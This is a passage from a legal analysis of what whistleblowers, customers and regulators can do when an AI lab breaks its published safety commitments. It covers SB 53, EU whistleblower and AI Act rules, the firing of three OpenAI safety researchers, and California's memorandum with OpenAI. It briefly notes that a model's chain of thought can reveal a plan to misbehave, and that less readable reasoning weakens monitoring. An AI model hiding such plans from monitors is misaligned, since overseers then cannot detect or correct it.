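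Section 1102.5 also protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that would break the law. This protection may help the researcher on 22 February more than anything in SB 53. If the lab asks her to approve the launch plan, she can refuse because the release would violate the lab's framework, without waiting for the violation to happen.

This answers much of the criticism about who is protected, but not the criticism about danger. If an engineer outside the safety team finds that an unreleased model gives expert help with a biological weapon, but the lab has broken no law, Section 1102.5 doesn't protect a report of the danger. SB 53 does, but only if a covered employee makes the report. The complaint in the 2024 letter is therefore still justified for most of a lab's staff in California.

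### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois avoid this gap through their general whistleblower laws. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects employees, former employees and some independent contractors who reasonably believe that an employer's conduct is illegal or poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. They can report to a supervisor or a public body. The law sets no minimum number of casualties, so the engineer who found the dangerous model would have a much better case in New York than in California.

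In Illinois, SB 315 leaves the state's Whistleblower Act in place. That act uses a similar danger test but requires only a good-faith belief. An employee can report to a government agency, a supervisor, an officer or a board member. The remedies include reinstatement, back pay and up to $10,000 in additional damages. SB 315 will require large labs to follow their frameworks from 1 January 2028, and employees will then also be able to report a lab's failure to do so as a violation of state law.

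In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects current and former employees, job applicants, shareholders, contractors and people who work for contractors. An outside evaluator's staff could therefore be protected when they report a lab, which they would not be under SB 53. The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach. Breaches that are very likely to happen also count, so a researcher who has seen plans for a launch that would very likely breach the Act does not have to wait for the launch to report it.

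A European employee can report inside the company or go straight to an authority, such as the AI Office. Whoever runs the internal channel must acknowledge the report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The employee may go public if nobody takes appropriate action in time. In some cases she may go public immediately, including when there is good reason to fear an imminent danger to the public. If the employer then harms her, it must prove that it had a justified reason unrelated to the report.

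The Directive still has two weaknesses for an employee who objects to a broken safety commitment. To be protected, she must report a suspected breach of the AI Act, but a lab can depart from its framework under the Code of Practice without breaching the Act. The Directive also takes effect through each member state's law, so it will usually help someone in a lab's Dublin or Paris office more than someone in San Francisco.

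### Is there any federal protection?

Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for AI. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with bipartisan support on 15 May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026. Lau and colleagues reported in their September roundup that Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and Grassley's may have been one of them. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described Grassley's bill as still pending on 5 November.

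The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Bills do not carry over from one Congress to the next, so if Grassley's bill hasn't passed by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors at AI companies who report security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, violations of federal law related to AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to the public. The last category would help staff who see a serious risk that no law prohibits. As introduced, the bill would entitle an employee who wins their case to reinstatement and double back pay, but it offers no reward for reporting misconduct.

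Securities law already protects employees at some labs. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers companies that have registered a class of securities with the SEC or must file reports with it, along with most of their subsidiaries. Staff at Meta and Google DeepMind can use it because Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are listed. Staff at any other lab that goes public gain the same protection once its share registration takes effect. The US Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that the act can also protect people who work for a listed company's contractors.

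Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees only when they report suspected fraud or violations of SEC rules, and skipping a safety test is neither by itself. But suppose a publicly traded lab tells investors that outside evaluators test every model. An employee who knows this is untrue might reasonably believe that the lab is misleading shareholders, and the law could protect her if she told a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. Her case would be much weaker if the lab had told investors nothing about testing.

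The Dodd-Frank Act, which also covers unlisted companies, protects employees who report possible securities violations to the SEC. If a case succeeds and leads to sanctions above $1 million, the SEC can pay them 10% to 30% of the money it collects. SEC rules also prohibit companies, listed or not, from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the agency. A lab that lies to the government about its safety work to win a contract may also violate the False Claims Act, a federal law that lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of the money recovered.

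### Why did OpenAI fire three safety researchers?

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak studied whether people can monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working on a problem. This reasoning can show that a model is planning to misbehave. Balesni tested models for misalignment, and Wang co-led the company's safety cases programme. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the three had raised concerns inside OpenAI about new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand.

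In August 2026 Balesni and others at OpenAI proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't see. Balesni said he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also said OpenAI had authorised him to speak with Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the proposal. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation.

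On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak within weeks. Its security staff asked Korbak, Balesni and Wang to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Greenblatt. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) had covered the dismissals by 1 October.

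The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason for firing them, none of them in writing. Korbak wrote that the company objected, without giving details, to how he had communicated with METR, even though "talking to METR was my job". He believes he was really fired for warning for months about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

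Wang said OpenAI fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for work, and said she had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. She said she later opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes the reason Wang gave for her firing harder to understand.

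OpenAI says all three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that, according to the company, they did so more than once and the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

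In their open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of the leak. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. Greenblatt likewise denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

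The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not said publicly what information it accuses the three of mishandling, so outsiders can't check its main claim. Mowshowitz acknowledges that OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for saying so little, but notes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. Wang's public support for slowing AI development is weak evidence of a motive, because the letter says 394 OpenAI employees signed the same petition. OpenAI could also have sincerely but wrongly suspected the three of a leak.

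The researchers asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. That is a reasonable request whichever account is true. If the rules were clear, OpenAI could show more easily that someone had broken them, and other employees would know what they could safely say. (The terms it later announced for outside assessors restrict some of these conversations to staff whom it has approved.)

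By early December 2026, no lawsuit or agency complaint by any of the three researchers had become public. The main official response came from Congress, where 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence. They also wanted Sam Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They asked for answers by 13 November, but a letter from individual members of Congress is not a subpoena, and no reply from OpenAI had become public by early December.

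### Is METR a protected recipient?

Casar's letter calls the three "apparent whistleblowers", which may be fair in everyday speech, but their legal protection depends on whom they told. California law probably doesn't protect them for anything they told METR or Greenblatt. The table shows the protection under each law, whether or not that law would apply to employees in California.

| Law | Would it protect a report to METR? | Reason |
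|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not | METR is not an authority, a manager or a covered employee |
| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | Probably not | METR is not a government agency, a manager or a fellow employee |
| New York Labor Law section 740 | Probably not | It protects reports to supervisors and public bodies |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Possibly | It covers a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer, if that supervisor tells the employer |
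| EU Whistleblower Directive | Only in some cases | A lab may appoint an outside body to run its internal reporting channel |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Probably not | As introduced, it covers reports to authorities, Congress and people inside the company |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Probably not | It covers federal agencies, Congress and people inside the company |

Korbak has the best argument for an exception in California. OpenAI had agreed to METR's investigation and made him its contact, so he could argue that telling METR about a problem was a way of reporting it to the managers in charge of the investigation. Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally. But METR worked independently of OpenAI and had no authority to correct anything there, so a court would have to read the list of recipients very broadly to include it.

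If OpenAI fired Korbak only because of how he communicated with METR, which he says is the reason it gave him, the dismissal might be lawful even if it was unfair and damaging to safety. He would have a stronger claim if OpenAI really fired him for warning his own managers, as he believes, because SB 53 and section 1102.5 can both protect reports made to managers.

All three probably count as covered employees, given their jobs. But Korbak would still have to show that his warnings were about something the law covers. A general warning that future models may be harder to monitor does not obviously disclose a violation or a specific existing danger. His claim would be much stronger if he had told managers that OpenAI was breaking a promise in its safety framework or misleading the public about its monitoring. The public accounts don't show whether he did.

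Balesni would face a similar difficulty, since proposing a better industry standard isn't the same as reporting that an employer has broken an existing one. Wang's claim looks weakest on the public facts, because in her petition she asked the government to slow AI development but reported nothing specific about OpenAI. She might have raised other concerns internally that would qualify for protection.

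If any of the researchers showed that a protected report had contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired that person anyway. Having given only vague, verbal reasons would weaken the company's case, unless it had better records from its investigation. The researchers couldn't use the messages that disappeared to prove that their conversations were harmless.

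Section 1102.5 would leave the recipient problem in place but widen what counts as a report. For example, if one of the three told managers that the July attack on Hugging Face had broken computer crime laws, that could qualify without any link to a safety framework. Illinois law would not normally apply to people dismissed from jobs in California, and the federal bill was not in force. Sarbanes-Oxley would protect them only if they had reported suspected fraud and could show that the act covered OpenAI when it fired them.

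An employee who wants to tell an outside evaluator about a broken commitment should therefore also report it to a manager or the attorney general, preferably first. The law may protect that report, but it doesn't protect the conversation with the evaluator. She also needs to check what the lab lets her share. Anthropic's rules on sharing information with METR, for example, exclude model architectures, the main subject of OpenAI's leak investigation.

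Legislators could fix this by adding outside evaluators to the list of recipients. Labs would object that each added recipient makes it more likely that designs very valuable to competitors will leak. A narrower law could protect only reports that go to an evaluator the lab has already hired, concern a published safety commitment, and leave out technical details the evaluator doesn't need. Under that law, OpenAI could still have punished an employee for leaking details of Astra's design, but not for telling METR about a skipped test.

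### Can a protected employee stop a release?

None of these laws gives an employee the power to stop a release. According to Casar's letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, the warning reached people who could act on it in time. Whistleblower law could have protected the two employees from punishment, but the executives still had the authority to decide how testing was done.

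Similarly, if the invented lab fired the researcher on 24 February for making a protected report, a judge might order it to take her back within days, but the untested model could still go on sale on 1 March. Her refusal to approve the launch would delay it only if the lab's own rules required her approval, and even then her managers could let someone else approve it.

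## What can customers do?

A customer can stop paying, which needs no special legal right. This may be a large customer's most effective objection, but the lab doesn't have to answer it or correct anything. Whether a customer can do more depends on how it uses the model. A consumer uses a lab's chatbot for personal purposes, free or by subscription. A business buyer pays for access for its own staff or software. A downstream provider builds the model into its own AI system, as the business customer in the running example did.

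Many businesses buy a lab's models through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. Their contract may then be with the cloud company alone, which probably promised nothing about how the lab would test the model.

### Complaining to the AI Office

The clearest statutory right that any customer has is in Article 89 of the EU's AI Act, which lets downstream providers complain to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, that a lab has infringed the Act. According to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the complaint must concern Articles 53 to 55, and the lab must have placed the model on the EU market. Those articles require labs to give downstream providers certain information and, for the most advanced models, to evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

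Under Article 89, the complainant must name the lab's point of contact, describe the facts, identify the provisions at issue and explain why it thinks the lab infringed them. The Commission also asks the complainant to explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider, and encourages supporting documents.

A complaint that relied only on the lab's broken promise would be weak, because departing from a framework doesn't necessarily infringe the Act. The customer in the example would have a stronger complaint if it cited Article 55, which requires state-of-the-art evaluation of the most advanced models. It could attach the safety report showing that no outsider tested the model, and point out that the Code of Practice generally calls for outside evaluators. The lab's promise would then be evidence that the lab itself thought outside testing was necessary. A complaint about missing documentation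 would be easier to prove, since the customer knows what the lab sent it.

The AI Office must examine the complaint, keep it confidential and tell the complainant if it is ineligible. It doesn't have to open proceedings or reach a decision by a particular date. If it opens proceedings because of the complaint and later decides to close them without a penalty, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires it to let the complainant give its views first. The complainant has no such opportunity if proceedings are never opened. Once the lab has received preliminary findings, it can see much of the Commission's file, but the regulation gives the complainant no equivalent access.

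A complaint could still lead to action while a departure continues. The Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, even before it opens proceedings. To do so, it must find an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The invented lab's missing test probably wouldn't justify such an order without some evidence that the model was dangerous.

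Complaining is also risky for a company that depends on the lab. The company must identify itself, and PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Commission keeps complainants' personal data for ten years after closing a file. The lab may learn who complained when it uses its right to see the evidence. Article 89 does not prohibit the lab from ending the contract in response. A start-up whose only product runs on that lab's model might reasonably stay quiet about one missing test.

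No Article 89 complaint had become public by early December 2026, though someone may have filed one, given the confidentiality rule. The Office has at least begun to use its enforcement powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after those powers took effect.

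### Why the general complaint right is less useful

Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the current text of the article. The AI Office has its own online tool for these complaints. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, consumers, companies and public interest organisations can all use it.

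The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts complaints only about AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, and expressly excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55. A consumer could use it to complain that a lab's chatbot failed to disclose that it was an AI, but not that the lab had skipped a safety evaluation of the model behind the chatbot. The Midas Project could not use it for that either, however good its evidence. It would have to persuade a downstream provider to complain, or send its evidence to the AI Office informally.

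European consumers may be able to act through approved consumer organisations. The EU's directive on representative actions, which covers the AI Act, lets these organisations ask a court to stop an infringement that harms consumers collectively, and sometimes to order compensation. An organisation that sued over a skipped evaluation would still have to prove a breach of the Act, and it would have less access to the lab's records than the AI Office has.

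### Do the American AI statutes give customers a claim?

None of the three state statutes gives customers a right to sue when a lab breaks its framework, though their wording differs. New York's RAISE Act states that nothing in it creates "a private right of action associated with violations of this article" (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, 2026). According to its official synopsis, Illinois's SB 315 has the same rule (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

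California's wording gives customers more room than New York's to argue that they can sue. The California Legislature let only the attorney general seek the penalty, but it preserved existing remedies. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private people sue over "unlawful" business practices, including violations of other statutes. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed customers to bring such a claim over a federal banking statute, even though Congress had repealed the right to sue under that statute.

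A customer could argue that SB 53 works the same way, because the customer is seeking its money back and a court order, not the state's penalty. The lab would reply that legislators wanted only the attorney general to enforce frameworks. The customer's reading fits the text better, but no court appears to have ruled on it. Even if the customer won this argument, it would still have to show that the violation cost it money.

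SB 53 gives customers two places to send a concern. With each new model, a lab must publish a way for people to contact it, though it doesn't have to reply. California's Office of Emergency Services must also accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public, but a missing test is not a critical safety incident under the statute. The Office must review labs' incident reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

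### What a customer must show under California consumer law

The Unfair Competition Law also covers misleading statements. A private person who sues over one must show that it was likely to deceive a reasonable customer, that they relied on it, and that they lost money or property as a result. The attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone relied on the statement or that the state itself lost money or property, so the law is easier for him to use in the suit against OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes that suit.

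Customers can have a claim even if their loss is small and the product works perfectly. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), a company had labelled its locks "Made in U.S.A." although they contained foreign parts or were partly made abroad. The California Supreme Court held that buyers had lost money if they would not have bought the locks without the label. The same reasoning could help someone who paid for an AI model that the lab had promised to test but didn't. They would need to prove that the promise affected their decision to buy, but not that the model was dangerous.

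Suppose two companies start paying the invented lab $10,000 a month for its new model in March 2027. One read the safety framework in February and recorded that outside testing was a reason for choosing this lab. The other first read the framework on 1 June, after paying $30,000.

| What the buyer must show | Read the framework in February | First read it in June |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading statement | From 1 March the lab's website promised a test that this model never had | Same |
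| Reliance | Its record from February shows that the promise mattered | None, unless it had seen the promise somewhere else |
| Lost money | It would have paid less or bought from another lab | It paid the same price, but not because of the promise |

The buyer who read the framework has a good claim, but the lab has a reasonable defence. The lab disclosed in its safety report on 1 March that no outside evaluator had taken part, so it could argue that a careful business would have known this before paying. The buyer could answer that a business shouldn't have to search a technical report to find out whether the sales page is accurate.

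The lab could also cite *Linear Technology v. Applied Materials* (2007), in which a California appeals court refused to let a large company use the Unfair Competition Law in a dispute over its own commercial contracts. The buyer's best reply is that the lab made its promise to everyone who visited the website, not in a private negotiation.

Even a successful claim might not recover much. The Unfair Competition Law allows restitution and court orders, but not damages. If a judge decided that the untested model was worth 10% less than a tested one, the buyer would get back $3,000 of its $30,000. The buyer could not use this law to recover the cost of rebuilding its product around another model. A court order to stop advertising untested models as tested would probably matter more to the lab than the refund.

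The second buyer has little chance of getting its money back, because it can't have relied on a statement it hadn't seen. If it keeps paying after 1 June, it can't claim it was deceived into making those payments either. It might try the argument based on SB 53, but it would still need to explain how the violation, rather than its ordinary wish to use the model, cost it money.

Consumers can also use California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, which allows damages. It covers only individuals who buy goods or services for personal, family or household use, and courts have disagreed about whether software qualifies. Someone who uses a free chatbot usually can't show that they lost money. A person who pays $20 a month would spend $60 in three months, so a 10% price reduction would be worth $6. A claim that small makes sense only as part of a class action, in which one person sues on behalf of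 many.

New York's general consumer law does not formally require claimants to show reliance, but they must show that misleading conduct caused them an actual injury. That is still difficult for someone who never saw the promise.

### The labs' own terms

Much of what a customer can do in practice depends on the lab's terms of service. The table compares the standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced in mid-2025. Labs sometimes revise these terms, and large customers often negotiate their own, so a particular customer's terms may differ.

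| Question | OpenAI's services agreement, 2025 | Anthropic's commercial terms, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the contract include the safety framework? | No | No |
| Do statements outside the contract count as terms? | No, under an "entire agreement" clause | No, under a similar clause |
| Does the lab disclaim warranties it has not expressly given? | Yes | Yes |
| Where do disputes go? | Arbitration | Arbitration, after an attempt to settle |
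| Can the lab change the terms alone? | Yes, with notice of important changes | Yes, usually 30 days after posting them |
| Can the customer leave over a breach? | Yes, if the lab does not correct a material breach | Yes, and also without any breach |

Under terms like these, the missing test does not breach the contract, so the customer cannot use its right to leave over a breach. A customer with no minimum spending commitment can leave anyway, but it has to pay to move its product to another model and has no contractual claim to a refund.

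An "entire agreement" clause is less effective against a claim that the lab misled the customer into buying. Under section 1668 of California's Civil Code, a company can't use a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud. A clause stating that the customer has not relied on anything outside the contract would be a bigger obstacle, because the lab could use it as evidence that the customer didn't rely on the safety framework. A buyer that cares about the framework should either refuse that clause or list the framework as an exception to it.

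Arbitration makes a customer's objection less public because a private arbitrator decides the dispute, usually without a public hearing. The decision also doesn't bind the lab in disputes with other customers. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms required individual arbitration, although new users could opt out within 30 days. This largely rules out a class action over $6 each for users who didn't opt out.

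California limits such clauses. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the state's Supreme Court refused to enforce an arbitration clause that would have stopped a consumer from seeking an order to protect the public, whether in court or in arbitration. A subscriber who relied on a false testing promise could still ask for an order against the false advertising, even if she could not bring a class action for refunds.

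### What a negotiated clause could add

National Law Review warns businesses that AI vendors may use contracts to pass on compliance duties, audit rights and usage restrictions. A large customer can ask the vendor to accept duties too. For example, the invented lab could agree to supply a new model only after an outside test. It could also agree to give 14 days' written notice if it plans to skip a test, and to let the customer keep the previous model or leave with a refund of prepaid fees.

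If the lab followed this clause, the customer would learn of the missing test by 15 February 2027, a week before the safety researcher in the original example and three and a half months before the customer's own yearly review. The customer could then object before the release, and the lab would have a contractual duty to respond. Because the contract would contain both the promise and the remedy, the customer would not need to show that it had read the framework or calculate how much less an untested model was worth.

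The clause would not stop the lab from releasing the model to everyone else. The lab might still resist it, because a promise to one important customer could delay a product for thousands of others. The customer could settle for the notice and the right to keep the old model, which would restrict the lab much less. A small business that accepts the standard terms online probably can't negotiate even that, so it benefits only if larger customers persuade the lab to change the terms for everyone.

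### Lawsuits by customers and users

No court appears to have decided whether a lab owes a customer or user anything for breaking a published safety commitment. The best-known related case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, concerns a death rather than a customer's overpayment. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. They brought claims for a defective product, negligence and violations of California's Unfair Competition Law.

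In October 2025 the parents amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had weakened its rules on self-harm before their son's death. They pointed to changes in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that their son had broken its terms of use, including the rule against bypassing safeguards. No court appears to have decided these claims yet.

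The parents used the Model Spec mainly as evidence that OpenAI knew of a safer design and chose another. They did not have to show that anyone in the family had read it, because a person injured by a defective product doesn't need to have relied on a promise about it. That makes such a claim a promising way to use a published commitment. But the claim requires an injury, so it could not help the business customer whose untested model has worked without an accident.

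States have brought similar complaints. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users when California filed its case in November.

A few days before California sued OpenAI, Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI. To prevent further harm, they asked for a halt to further AI development, arguing that the companies cannot adequately control their systems, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*. A halt would do far more than correct one broken promise, and the nonprofits may also struggle to show that they have standing to sue.

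## What can regulators do, and how early?

State attorneys general don't face the standing problem that customers and nonprofits do, and they can demand documents that watchdogs can't see. But they have used these powers against labs mostly after something went wrong.

| When | Official | Power | Public use against a lab by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a release | California's attorney general | Ask a court to stop a planned violation | None |
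| Before a release | European Commission | Keep a model off the market in urgent cases | None |
| During deployment | State attorneys general | Subpoena documents | Alabama and California, to OpenAI |
| During deployment | European Commission | Demand information, evaluate a model, order changes or a withdrawal | Requests for information since August |
| After a departure | California's attorney general | Seek a penalty under SB 53 | None |
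| After a departure | State attorneys general | Sue over misleading statements | California and Florida, among others |
| After a departure | European Commission | Fine the lab | None |

### Stopping a release

No American official has to approve a model before a lab releases it, but SB 53 gives California some early information. Every three months by default, a large lab must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The Office cannot order the lab to hold a model back, and the lab doesn't have to mention a promise it is about to break.

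California's attorney general has a better tool in an older law, the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court issue an order against anyone who "proposes to engage" in an unlawful business practice. Suppose the safety researcher in the running example tells him about the launch plan on 22 February. The attorney general could argue that the lab is proposing to violate SB 53 by releasing a model without the outside test in its framework, and ask for a temporary order before 1 March.

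He would start with an advantage over a private plaintiff. The California Supreme Court held in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983) that if a government seeks such an order under a law that provides for it, and will probably win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant unless the defendant shows otherwise.

The difficulty for an attorney general is getting a court order quickly. In May 2020 California and three cities sued Uber and Lyft for treating their drivers as contractors. A judge granted a preliminary order in August, and an appeals court upheld it in October in *People v. Uber Technologies* (2020). The order was still on hold in November, when voters changed the law. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days, but would want to know why a missing test is so urgent. The lab could also delete the promise from its framework,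 which would remove much of the attorney general's case.

The European Commission may learn about a model earlier. A lab must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the AI Act's computing threshold, or of learning that it will, which can be months before release. But a missing test alone probably wouldn't meet the conditions for an interim order to keep the model off the market.

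### What the Commission can order

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Its AI Office usually begins by asking for documents and information. If the Office still can't tell whether the lab is complying, or wants to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The lab must give the evaluators access to the model, which can include the source code.

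The Commission can then require the lab to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A lab that refuses, or answers a request with misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act also lets the AI Office open a "structured dialogue" with a lab before ordering anything. If the lab then offers commitments to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. If the invented lab offered to have an outsider test every new model and the Commission made that offer binding, the lab could not simply rewrite the promise and explain the change 30 days later, as SB 53 allows.

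The AI Office made a modest start in August by sending requests for information, which a lab has to answer, unlike questions from the Midas Project. By early December, no fine or order to withdraw a model had become public.

### Penalties in California, New York and Illinois

Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation when a large lab fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited misleading statement, fails to report a critical safety incident, or breaks its own framework.

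New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for each later one. The act also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large labs. Illinois also relies on its attorney general, but the framework duty there doesn't begin until 2028.

The maximum penalty depends on what counts as one violation. For releasing one untested model, the invented lab might face up to $2 million in California: $1 million for breaking its framework and $1 million for telling customers that it tests every model. If it released three untested models and a court counted only the breaches of its framework, the maximum would be $3 million in California and $7 million in New York. In either state, the lab could pay the penalty and keep selling the models unless the attorney general also obtained a court order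 to stop the sales.

As of early December 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had not publicly sought a penalty under SB 53, even after the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. He could still seek one within the time limits on government claims.

### California's memorandum with OpenAI

Bonta has separate powers over OpenAI because a nonprofit controls it and California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state. He could have gone to court over OpenAI's plan to recapitalise its for-profit business as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, but he negotiated instead. In a memorandum dated 27 October 2025, the California Attorney General's Office (2025) agreed that he "shall not object to the Recapitalization" in return for commitments from OpenAI.

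Bonta's promise not to object has conditions. OpenAI must have given him accurate information and left out no facts material to his review. The nonprofit's board must approve the deal. There must also be no material change to OpenAI's "business, condition, operations, or otherwise" that would require the company to update the information.

One commitment lets the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models", even if the release would be allowed under OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot sit on the public benefit corporation's board but may attend its meetings. On safety questions, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests.

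The committee could use this power to stop a departure from the safety framework before it happened, but Bonta cannot order it to act. If its members allowed a model's release to please investors, he could argue that they had broken the rule that they consider only the mission, though he would need evidence of their reasons.

The nonprofit must also give him at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to certain corporate changes. The notice has to include all material facts, or the 21 days don't start. He can hire experts to review the change, and the nonprofit must pay their reasonable costs.

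| What OpenAI plans to do | Advance notice to California |
|---|---|
| Hand over control of the public benefit corporation | 21 days |
| Change the corporation's mission | 21 days |
| Remove the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduce its other special rights | 21 days |
| Move either headquarters out of California | 21 days |
| Materially change the safety committee's authority | Yes, but with no fixed period |
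| Weaken the safety framework | None |
| Release a model without a promised test | None |

The 21-day notice requirement does not cover departures from the safety framework. OpenAI would have to notify the attorney general before moving its headquarters to Texas, but not before releasing a model that lacked a promised safeguard. When notice is required, it gives him time to object but no power to veto the change.

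The regular meetings could fill some of this gap. Senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, or more often as needed, and a committee of the nonprofit's board must be available twice a year. OpenAI must also provide timely information about its operations. If the invented lab had signed the same terms and met officials in January and April, its 1 March release would fall between meetings. The attorney general could ask for an extra meeting in February, but only if someone had told him why it was needed.

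OpenAI also agreed that its public benefit corporation (PBC) would publish the OpenAI Charter, which describes "the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The charter contains the 2018 promise to step aside for a safety-conscious rival, which OpenAI's April 2026 principles omit. Bonta could reasonably ask whether the company still uses the charter's principles, although keeping the text on a website might satisfy the narrowest reading of this part of the agreement.

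Disputes under the memorandum go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The last numbered paragraph states that the attorney general "expressly reserves all rights and waives none". That seems to conflict with his promise not to object, but a court could give effect to both, because he agreed not to contest one corporate transaction under stated conditions and kept every other claim. Another paragraph preserves both sides' rights in any other litigation, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that the memorandum prevents him from suing over its later safety practices.

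The California Attorney General's Office says in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions ensure "safety will be prioritized". The memorandum gives Bonta good tools for protecting the people and bodies who make safety decisions at OpenAI, but much less control over what they decide.

### Delaware's statement and the call to reopen the deal

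OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so the deal also had to pass a review by that state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. Under Delaware law she represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". She issued a Statement of No Objection after reviewing the deal for more than a year. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments she required before issuing it. Most of them match California's, including the safety committee's power to halt a release.

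OpenAI must also give Jennings advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". This wording is broader than California's list of four changes, but it still wouldn't naturally cover a skipped safety test, which is a decision about a product, not corporate governance.

The two states also used different kinds of document. California and OpenAI both signed the memorandum, so Bonta can sue over a broken term much as a party to a contract would. Jennings issued a statement of her own position after OpenAI made its commitments. If OpenAI broke one, she would probably rely on her general authority over Delaware nonprofits and ask the state's Court of Chancery to intervene.

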